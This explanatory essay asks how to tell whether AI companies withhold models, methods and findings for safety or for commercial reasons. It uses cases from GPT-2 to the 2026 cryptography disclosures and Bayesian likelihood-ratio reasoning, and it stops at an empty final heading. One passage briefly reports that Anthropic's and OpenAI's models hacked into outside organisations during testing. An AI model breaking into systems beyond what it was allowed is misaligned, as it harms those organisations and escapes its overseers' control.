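# How to tell sincere safety motives from commercial ones in AI company secrecy

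## What AI companies keep secret and why their motives are doubted

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to their models but keep much secret about how they built them and what their tests found, and they sometimes withhold entire models. They often cite safety, arguing that some people would use what they withhold to do harm. Critics answer that the same secrecy stops rivals from copying a valuable product, and that companies cite safety because it sounds better. The argument became public in 2019, when OpenAI declined to release a text generator called GPT-2, and the secrets are now worth far more money.

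### What the companies hold back

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's knowledge and retrain it for other purposes. Some developers publish their weights, and these models are called open-weight models. OpenAI withheld the weights of the full GPT-2 in February 2019, and frontier labs now routinely withhold the weights of their leading models and sell access to them over the internet. They also keep their training methods and data secret. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about either when it launched GPT-4 in 2023.

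Sometimes a company keeps a whole model to itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to the public. A company's own use of a model, released or not, is called internal deployment.

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and a company can sell the answers while hiding the reasoning. When OpenAI launched its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and withheld the raw text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The commercial worry is distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, because full reasoning makes good training material.

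Companies can also keep secret what they know about their models, including test results and incidents. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including some on "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A missing incident report is harder for outsiders to notice. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. It found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, which hardly anyone else could have done (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). OpenAI had disclosed a hack by its own models only days earlier, and California's AI safety law did not cover that hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI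 safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Companies can also withhold safety research. A program that recognises machine-written text, for example, helps websites filter out fakes but also lets forgers check whether their fakes will pass. OpenAI published such a detector for GPT-2 in 2019 and acknowledged this drawback. A company that was more cautious, or less willing to share its work, would have kept the detector secret.

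Lastly, companies may withhold dangerous discoveries made by their models. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), the companies said that they had reported the findings to the US government and that the public faced no immediate threat. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

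*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much the industry did not disclose in 2024. It cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey of 14 major developers, in which the average score for openness was 32% on where training data came from, 47% on risks, 31% on the measures taken against those risks and 15% on the models' effects once in use. A low score is compatible with any motive, and may only mean that nobody took the time to write the information up.

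### Safety, commerce and the other explanations

A company has a safety motive when it withholds something because it believes its release could harm others, and a commercial motive when it does so to protect its revenue, market position or bargaining power. A pretext is a stated reason that did not drive the decision.

These definitions describe a company's motives, not whether its decision was wise. A company can sincerely fear a harm that would never have happened, or keep something dangerous out of circulation by luck while protecting its sales. It can also have both motives. For example, keeping a leading model's weights private protects the product and stops outsiders from removing its safeguards. In such a case, the useful question is whether the company would still have withheld the weights if it had only one of these reasons.

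A judge who considers only these two motives will still go wrong fairly often, because companies keep secrets for other reasons too.

A company may keep a large model in-house because it doesn't have enough chips to run it for millions of customers, whatever it thinks of the risks. It then has an incentive to cite caution, which sounds better in an announcement than a shortage of computing power.

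Fear of lawsuits is another reason for secrecy, because a developer that lists its training data shows copyright holders what they could sue over. Almost as soon as GPT-4 was released, some people suspected OpenAI of withholding details of its training data for this reason.

Embarrassment can motivate secrecy even when there is no legal reason for it. A poor test result or a model that breaks into somebody else's computers makes its maker look careless, and people hide such things even when disclosure would endanger nobody and lose no sales. This motive overlaps with the commercial one, since reputation helps sell products.

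Fear of theft is harder to classify as a safety or commercial motive. Bommasani and colleagues describe weights as "high-value assets" that developers must secure against insiders as well as outsiders, and they accept that security can be an argument against transparency. But the thief might be a competitor or might be planning an attack, and the company protects the weights in the same way against both. So when a company says it withheld something for security, readers can't tell its motive until it says which kind of theft it feared.

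Finally, the decision to withhold a model may not be the company's. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its model Fable from public release, citing cybersecurity concerns. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed two weeks later to make the model available, with a new guardrail that Anthropic said would reject some "benign requests". Because the government imposed the suspension, it is not evidence of Anthropic's own caution or greed.

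### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages only to predict the next word. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue it for several coherent paragraphs, which was new. With the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a much smaller version of the model, a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

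OpenAI feared that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automatically produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

Reactions to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 were mixed. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether the decision was correct, but thought OpenAI had handled it badly and objected that the lab had hinted at danger without giving evidence. Others accused OpenAI of manufacturing hype, a charge that a former OpenAI intern discussed the next month in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). This was already a suspicion of self-interest, but an unusual one, because OpenAI would supposedly gain from publicizing the fact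 that it was keeping something secret.

In May OpenAI switched to what it called staged release, putting out larger versions one at a time and watching what happened. It had already released the 124-million-parameter version in February, and it followed with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger models under non-commercial agreements.

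By November OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan". The February announcement had promised only to discuss the strategy publicly in six months and contained no plan for a staged release. MIT Technology Review described the May decision as a revision of OpenAI's stance. OpenAI's later account made the history slightly neater than it was, which is little evidence about its motives but a good reason to judge a company's decision by what the company wrote when it made it.

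During the nine months, researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the next size down 6.72 and the one below that 6.07, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the largest version would add little to what was already out. But a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on extremist writing and used it to produce synthetic propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector identified the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

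OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of actual misuse so far. Its monitors had found people discussing misuse on public forums, but no sign that they were building anything. Solaiman and colleagues added that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. They also reported that students had replicated GPT-2. One, Connor Leahy, decided against publishing his version, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. As others became able to build such models, withholding the original became less effective.

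None of this settles whether OpenAI was sincere in February. The lack of visible misuse is consistent with either an exaggerated danger or a real one that the delay postponed. Still, OpenAI named its fears in advance, let outsiders study them, published evidence both for and against them, and then released the model for free. It was selling no GPT-2 product in those months that secrecy could have protected. A cynic can cite little more than publicity and recruiting as motives, though the February announcement did end with a hiring notice.

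### GPT-4 and the joint reason

Four years later, OpenAI had become a "capped profit" company with billions in investment, mainly from Microsoft. It sold access to GPT-4 from launch in March 2023 but kept secret how it had made the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains pages of exam scores but no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models in the same sentence. It also said it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those considerations against the scientific value of openness.

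Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked competition above safety as a reason for the company's secrecy about GPT-4. In an interview published the day after the launch, he told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He told Fortune that the main reason was "simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*). He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong," and expected safety to matter more as models became capable of serious harm.

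His remarks differed greatly from OpenAI's founding statement, which Fortune (2023) presented alongside them. The founders had promised in that statement to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic AI, found it hard to believe that competition and safety were OpenAI's only motives, because hiding the training data also made it harder for people to sue the company for appropriating their work. In a thread reposted in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023), he also complained that nobody could check the model for built-in biases without knowing what data it was trained on. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators. When Vincent asked Sutskever about the legal explanation, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same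 reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out having pirated material in its training data.

GPT-4 is an odd case to cite as proof that safety is a pretext, though people do, because OpenAI listed competition before safety, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said in two interviews that competition weighed more. The case does show that when a company gives two reasons together, readers learn little about how much each one mattered. Without Sutskever's interviews, nobody outside OpenAI could have known whether safety accounted for half of the decision or almost none of it.

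### The two accusations, and what is now at stake

These disputes led to two accusations that people still make. The first is that safety is a pretext. Critics say a company decides to keep something secret because it is worth money or because disclosure would bring lawsuits, and then cites safety because the public will accept that reason.

The second charge is that safety talk builds a regulatory moat, meaning a rule that protects established companies because newcomers find it harder to meet. On this account, a company that declares its own model too dangerous to release is trying to frighten lawmakers into imposing tests and licences that rich companies can afford but start-ups cannot. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of roughly this in October 2025. The charge concerns what a company wants from government, so critics could also make it against a company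 that withheld nothing.

By late 2026 the dispute extended from details missing in a technical report to entire models kept from the public. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees doubt these can ever be released safely. Anthropic's restriction of its model Claude Mythos has raised similar questions. People inside both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, or whether to train them at all. Some employees told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

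Withholding a model would not necessarily cost a company money. Under one proposal that Mills describes, companies would keep their strongest models in-house but still offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics, so a company could withhold a model and still earn money from it.

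## How an observation can separate the motives

When a company withholds a model and calls it dangerous, people see caution or greed depending on whether they trust the company. The announcement can't settle the disagreement, because a company would probably publish the same words with either motive. Telling the motives apart requires finding actions that a company would be more likely to take with one motive than with the other.

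Intelligence analysts often face this problem. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) calls evidence diagnostic when it changes how likely the competing explanations are relative to each other. He illustrates this in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* with a patient's temperature. A fever is good evidence that somebody is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because so many illnesses cause one.

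Heuer uses an example with made-up evidence to consider whether Iraq would retaliate after the US bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, since Saddam might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten and then do nothing. He does give weight to longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents, which would be more likely if Iraq were planning to retaliate. A company's press release, even if entirely true, has the same weakness as Saddam's statement.

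This is easy to forget when the evidence fits what one already believes. A critic might reason that a company protecting its profits would hide its training methods, and conclude that a company hiding them must be protecting its profits. The critic has mistaken the probability of secrecy given a commercial motive for the probability of a commercial motive given secrecy. Lawyers call this mistake the inversion fallacy, and *Combatting Bayesian Criticism* (Hampson, 2026) warns judges in criminal trials against it. To avoid it, the critic also needs to ask how likely the same secrecy would be if the company were afraid of misuse.

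### The rule, with invented numbers

The likelihood ratio compares those two probabilities. It is how probable an observation is if one explanation is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival explanation is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly a judge favours one explanation over the other before the observation, and the posterior odds are how strongly the judge should favour it afterwards. If the likelihood ratio has the safety motive in the numerator, a value above 1 supports the safety motive, a value below 1 supports the commercial one, and a value of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

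Suppose a company discovers something dangerous that it could not sell, and withholds it. It may then share the discovery with a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. The probabilities below are invented.

| Observation | Probability if safety-driven | Probability if commercial | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds a dangerous result it could not sell | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
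| Then shares it with a safety institute | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Then refuses to share it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If a judge starts at even odds that safety drove the decision, learning that the company withheld the result moves the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the company also shares the result, the odds rise to 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 to 1, or about 83%. If it refuses to share it, they fall to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to 1, or about 55%.

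A refusal changes the judge's view of the motive more than sharing does, because in this example a safety-driven company seldom refuses, while even a commercial one shares half the time, perhaps to please a regulator. Companies may share such things in confidence, so an outsider who has heard nothing about sharing has not observed a refusal.

The result also depends on the starting odds. Suppose a sceptic starts at 1 to 4 that the motive is safety, and an admirer starts at 4 to 1. After the company withholds and shares, both multiply their odds by 4.8, so the sceptic ends at 1.2 to 1 and the admirer at 19.2 to 1, or 95%. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) shows political scientists how to use the rule on single historical cases. One of its suggestions is to report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own prior odds.

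The 0.6 and the 0.2 are made up. Fairfield and Charman accept that such numbers involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", and recommend the method partly because it shows people where they disagree. A critic may think, for example, that profit-minded companies withhold results they can't sell half the time, to look responsible. The ratio for withholding then drops from 3 to 1.2, and the final probability after sharing from 83% to 66%. The two sides now know that they should be arguing about how often profit-minded companies withhold such results.

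Made-up numbers also help readers avoid overrating the evidence. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence as decisive at roughly 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, on a scale they borrow from the measurement of sound. The 4.8 decibels in the example is far below that. Readers who dislike numbers can use Hampson's version and compare how strongly they would expect the evidence if the explanation were true with how strongly they would expect it if the explanation were false.

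### Choosing the rival explanation

A likelihood ratio requires a specific alternative hypothesis, and "not safety" is too vague to be one. Fairfield and Charman imagine detectives finding a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, who would be unlikely to have it, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

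AI companies also keep secrets to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment. Suppose the dangerous result in the example also makes the company look careless. A company that feared embarrassment might withhold it with probability 0.6, the same as a safety-driven company. The withholding would still favour safety over commerce by 3 to 1, but it wouldn't help separate safety from embarrassment. Someone who had considered only safety and commerce would therefore be too confident that the motive was safety.

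When the evidence is a statement, Fairfield and Charman recommend treating it as the fact that a particular person made a claim, rather than as the claim itself. The judge then asks how likely that person would be to make the claim under each explanation. An executive would probably say "we withheld this for safety" whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Ilya Sutskever's admission that competition mattered more than safety in keeping GPT-4's details secret is much more informative, because OpenAI's chief scientist would have had little reason to tell two journalists this if the company had mainly feared misuse.

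### Why multiplying can mislead

Multiplying 3 by 1.6 is correct only if the probabilities of sharing already take into account that the company withheld the result. In symbols, where H is the explanation and E₁ and E₂ are the observations:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H)

The last term is the probability of sharing among companies that have that motive and have already withheld the result. It can differ a lot from the probability of sharing among all companies with that motive.

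Suppose commercial companies in general share half the time, but the few that withhold an unsaleable result are mostly trying to impress regulators and share 80% of the time, as safety-driven companies do. For a company that has withheld such a result, the ratio for sharing is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Multiplying by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 would count the same public-relations policy twice, once for the withholding and once for the sharing.

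The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the commercial companies that withhold such results do so mostly to avoid embarrassment, they might share the results with the government only 20% of the time. Sharing would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%.

Hampson calls the failure to notice such connections "dependence neglect" and gives the example of two witnesses who have talked to each other. Dependence neglect contributed to Sally Clark's wrongful conviction in Britain for murdering her two infant children. An expert witness had treated two cases of sudden infant death in one family as independent events, although one such death makes another in the same family more likely.

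Company statements are especially prone to this problem. If ten blog posts about caution each had a ratio of 1.2 and were independent, their combined ratio would be about 6 to 1. But if one communications team wrote all ten to the same brief, the last nine add almost no evidence.

### What the company would have done otherwise

The example treats companies as either safety-driven or commercial, but many are both. Fairfield and Charman deal with mixed motives in politics by listing five rival explanations, from "predominantly" one motive through "relatively equal" to "predominantly" the other. They admit it is hard to say where "predominantly" ends and "mostly" begins.

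Asking what the company would have done in other circumstances gives clearer categories. Would it have withheld the thing if it had been harmless? And would it have withheld it if it had been worthless to rivals? There are four possible pairs of answers:

- If the company would have released a harmless version but withheld a worthless one, safety drives the secrecy.
- If it would have withheld a harmless version but released a worthless one, commerce drives the secrecy.
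- If it would have withheld both, either motive would have been enough.
- If it would have released both, the company needed both motives together.

Safety is a pretext only when commerce drives the secrecy. When either motive would have been enough, the company can truthfully say that it would have withheld the information for safety alone, and its critics can truthfully say that it would have done so for money alone. This probably explains much of the disagreement. Such a company would not publish even if a new safeguard removed the danger, whereas a company that needed both motives would publish once either went away.

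Sutskever's interviews suggest that OpenAI would have hidden GPT-4's methods even if they had been harmless, so either the commercial motive drove the secrecy or each motive would have been enough on its own. To tell which, we would need to know whether OpenAI would still have hidden the methods if no competitor had wanted them, and the interviews don't settle that.

These questions can mislead if the company has a third motive. A company afraid of copyright suits would hide its training data even if the data were harmless and useless to rivals, so someone judging its motives would wrongly conclude that safety and commerce were each enough to explain the secrecy. It helps to also ask whether the company would have withheld a version that was both harmless and useless to rivals. If so, something else explains the secrecy.

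### Hazard and commercial value

Nobody can observe what a company would have decided if the same information had been harmless. But a company makes many decisions about what to publish, and some of its information is nearly harmless or nearly worthless to rivals. Sorting the information by hazard and commercial value shows which decisions could help separate the motives.

| | Low value to rivals | High value to rivals |
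|---|---|---|
| **High hazard** | Informative. Only a safety motive gives a reason to withhold, so secrecy supports safety and publication counts against it. | Secrecy is uninformative, because both motives give a reason to withhold. |
| **Low hazard** | Neither motive gives a reason to withhold, so secrecy suggests another cause, such as fear of lawsuits or lack of time. | Informative. Only a commercial motive gives a reason to withhold, so a company that cites safety here is probably using a pretext. |

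The weights of a leading model belong at the top right, where both motives favor secrecy, so keeping them secret reveals little about anyone's motives. GPT-2 in February 2019 belongs near the top left, since OpenAI feared misuse but had no product that secrecy would protect. A cheaper way of running a model that doesn't change what the model can do would belong at the bottom right.

Hazard here must mean the danger the company perceived when it made its decision. The Cornell study of GPT-2's credibility came after OpenAI decided to withhold the model, so it is evidence about whether fear of the model was justified, but hardly any evidence about whether OpenAI felt that fear.

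It is hard to decide where an item belongs in the table. A dangerous discovery that nobody would buy can still bring its owner publicity or influence with a government, so a determined critic can nearly always move an item from the left column to the right. A defender can move one from the bottom row to the top just as easily, by imagining a criminal clever enough to misuse it. The best protection against this is to place each item before finding out what the company did with it. Even then, the company often has the only good information about how dangerous the item is.

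The table also works only for things whose value depends on rivals not having them, such as weights and methods. But a company earns money by selling access to a finished model, so refusing to sell it can be a costly signal, meaning an act that an insincere company would find too expensive to imitate.

### Secrecy from one motive at a time

Organisations that come close to having only one of the motives make useful comparisons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies how to stop AI systems smarter than people from causing a catastrophe. It had no AI product to protect in November 2018, when its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit (Soares, 2018, *2018 update: our new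 research directions*).

Soares worried that a better understanding of how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful. Some ideas don't carry this risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks rounding errors in a calculation without speeding it up. But probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning that can sort pictures of cats, even though it can't sort them by itself. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI had found, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

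Soares expected the policy to make fundraising and recruiting harder and to cut researchers off from useful criticism, and he called these drawbacks substantial. This is strong evidence against a commercial motive, but MIRI had other motives besides fear of misuse. It was in a hurry and thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders wasted time. Its researchers also reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, partly because they no longer had to check each idea for danger before mentioning it. MIRI would probably have left some harmless work unpublished too, to save the effort of writing it up.

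Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment useful because it "generates data for the community" about its consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, had already predicted in its charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". That timing makes the prediction harder to dismiss as an excuse invented later to protect sales, but it does not show that safety was the reason OpenAI later published less.

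Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, is close to the opposite case. It built a large following for its Qwen models by letting people download them, then began to close some of them. In April 2026 it released three closed models in three days, which OODA Loop's *Alibaba Unveils Third Closed-Source AI Model in Focus on Profit* described as a sign that it meant to make money from its main AI services. The Edge Singapore explained that closed models let Alibaba keep more control and charge more users directly, at a time when its e-commerce business was weak. The Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* likewise described a strategic shift towards models the company could make money from.

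The Next Web reported that Alibaba planned to keep its next Qwen model open-weight but make its largest commercial users negotiate an agreement and perhaps pay (*Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its 'open' AI model*). A licence fee for big companies does nothing to stop a criminal from downloading the weights, so the plan makes sense as a way to raise revenue but not as a precaution. In November 2026, Alibaba released its flagship 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen4-Max, without open weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba may also worry about misuse, but commercial reasons would be enough to explain keeping the weights closed.

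The cases of MIRI and Alibaba show that either a safety motive or a commercial one can produce secrecy largely on its own, but not how often each does so at frontier labs, which have both a product to protect and staff who fear what it could do.

Alibaba closed its strongest models, including Qwen3.7-Max, but left the weights of less capable ones freely available, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-2. This pattern has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely helps to separate the motives. A company worried about safety would hold back its strongest model because it could do the most harm, and one seeking profit would do so because it could earn the most money.

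### Whose motive, and was it a good one?

"The company's motive" is shorthand for the reasons of many people, who may not agree. The Financial Times reported that disagreements over strategy at Alibaba led senior figures to leave the Qwen team. Even tiny MIRI was divided in 2018 about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, and the timing affected how much harm its ideas could do if published. At a frontier lab, a researcher might propose withholding a result out of fear, and an executive might approve because it helps sales. Asking whether the executive would have approved the proposal without the sales benefit, and whether anyone would have made it without the fear, is more useful than asking which of them reveals the company's true motive.

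People can also sincerely believe what suits them, as the technology analyst Ben Thompson has pointed out about AI companies and their profits. The benefit need not be financial. MIRI's researchers sincerely thought that publishing might be dangerous, and not publishing also spared them from having to justify their intuitions to outsiders. A likelihood ratio can help establish whether a belief drove a decision, but not whether the person would have held the belief if it had been inconvenient. Judging that requires cases in which the belief came to work against the person's interests and they either kept it or dropped it.

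Sincere secrecy can still be a mistake. MIRI gave up much of the outside criticism that might have improved its work, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Malo Bourgon quoted this in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* when explaining why MIRI was turning to policy and public communication. The research might have failed in the open too, so its failure doesn't prove that the secrecy was wrong. Judging that would require knowing how dangerous the unpublished ideas were and how much other researchers could have done with them, and neither depends on whether Soares was sincere about his reasons for secrecy.

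## Secrecy about things that cannot be sold

Secrecy reveals more about a company's motives when the company withholds something dangerous that it could never sell, such as instructions for making a poison. A safety motive explains such secrecy much better than a commercial one, as the table of hazard and value showed. Withholding something that would protect people suggests competition, embarrassment or lack of time instead.

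A company can get publicity even from poison instructions by announcing that its model can write them. It gets this publicity whether or not it publishes the instructions, so anyone judging its motives for secrecy should ask what it would lose by publishing them.

### Weaknesses in working cryptography

Cryptography protects online banking and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of these problems. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, which both posted (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that they had consulted the US government on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms.

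The companies' statements are weak evidence of how dangerous the methods are, but government agencies have also commented. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that on 2 December three US agencies said AI companies' discoveries affected cryptography in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". One of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, sounded more worried in a separate notice that called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

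Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the next day that the discovery was new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and thought it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

The danger therefore seems to come mainly from foreign governments. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A state with the methods and enough computers might do it first. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to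 decrypt later.

It is harder to see how either company would profit from hiding the methods. Neither is known for selling code-breaking, and secrecy gave neither much of a lead over the other because both had found weaknesses. An intelligence service might pay well for a way to read foreign messages, but the companies had already told the US government, the most obvious buyer.

Some doubt remains because the companies did not say which "methods" they were withholding. They could have meant the mathematics of an attack, which is dangerous and hard to sell, or the way they trained and ran a model to find the attack, which is valuable to rivals.

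### The results that Anthropic published

Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of systems designed to withstand quantum computers. One describes a new attack on two US standards, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Anthropic had shown the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November. Their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its own verdict the same day as the papers.

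CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack is far from practical because it needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still out of reach. The new result matters mainly because it shows that enlarging the systems in a certain way would increase their quantum security more slowly than experts had believed.

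These standards are already in use. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of them protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare. The hazard was low because the attack required so many resources, and Whitehouse said the undisclosed discovery was "not in the same ballpark".

Anthropic had already published two cryptographic attacks in July, both from its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes them as substantial advances that affected no production systems. One attacked HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out that nobody had deployed HAWK and that the attack roughly halved its bits of security without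 making a full-strength version practical to break. The other attacked a version of AES, a very widely used cipher, shortened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The attack still required an impractical amount of data.

Anthropic released working code for the HAWK attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code could recover a key from a weakened version of HAWK in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

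| Result | What an attacker would need | What Anthropic released |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK and shortened AES, July | A target that used these versions, which no production system did | Two papers and working code |
| Lattice attack, 30 November | A large quantum computer and more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations | The papers, with computer-checkable proofs |
| Undisclosed weaknesses, 5 December | Perhaps only enough computing power | No methods, dates or names of algorithms |

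Anthropic could not easily sell any of these results, and all of them came from models it wanted to keep ahead of rivals. If it had been hiding cryptographic methods to protect its techniques, it would probably have hidden them in July and November too. Instead, its secrecy matched the hazard. It published the two sets of results that outsiders judged remote from any practical attack and withheld the one that worried the NSA.

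These three items are a small sample from one company. OpenAI's closest comparable result is its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use this refutation and are slightly faster than earlier ones. So a result with some cryptographic use did become public, but the comparison is weak because the result was general mathematics and OpenAI may not have foreseen that use.

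### The government's part in the secrecy

The companies may have withheld the methods because officials wanted them to. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this line of work, partly because officials feared China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them paused. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but nobody disputes that officials helped shape the disclosure. When journalists asked Whitehouse why the details were secret, he said the question was "for NSA".

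Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety-driven company left to itself would withhold the methods with probability 0.9, and a commercial one with probability 0.3. Withholding then favours the safety motive by 3 to 1. If officials ask for secrecy, the safety-driven company agrees with probability 0.98. The commercial one wants to stay on good terms with the government, so it agrees with probability 0.9, and the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1. If officials did ask, the companies' continued silence is hardly evidence of their own motives.

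Comparing the lattice results doesn't remove this problem. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic also showed those results to the US government before publication. Officials may have had no objection to releasing them.

The companies' actions before officials intervened would be better evidence of their motives. Fear of harm would be the natural explanation if they told the government within days and had already restricted access, but it would be less plausible if they kept a saleable secret for months and reported it only when they had to. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they have withheld the dates, so outsiders can't check.

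Hazard also explains the secrecy about those dates less well than it explains the rest. The dates might help a foreign government work out which generation of models is strong enough to find the weaknesses. They might also show that a company was slow to report, or reveal to competitors how fast its unreleased models are improving. Without the dates, an outsider can't rule out any of these reasons for withholding them.

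The companies also used the statement to defend their freedom to continue the research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a co-founder of Duality Technologies, who argued that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger (Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). The companies have a commercial reason to defend this freedom, because limits on research would hurt their business. But someone who sincerely feared the weaknesses could defend it too, because if the research stopped, labs in other countries might still find them, and defenders would have had no warning.

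### Was it advertising?

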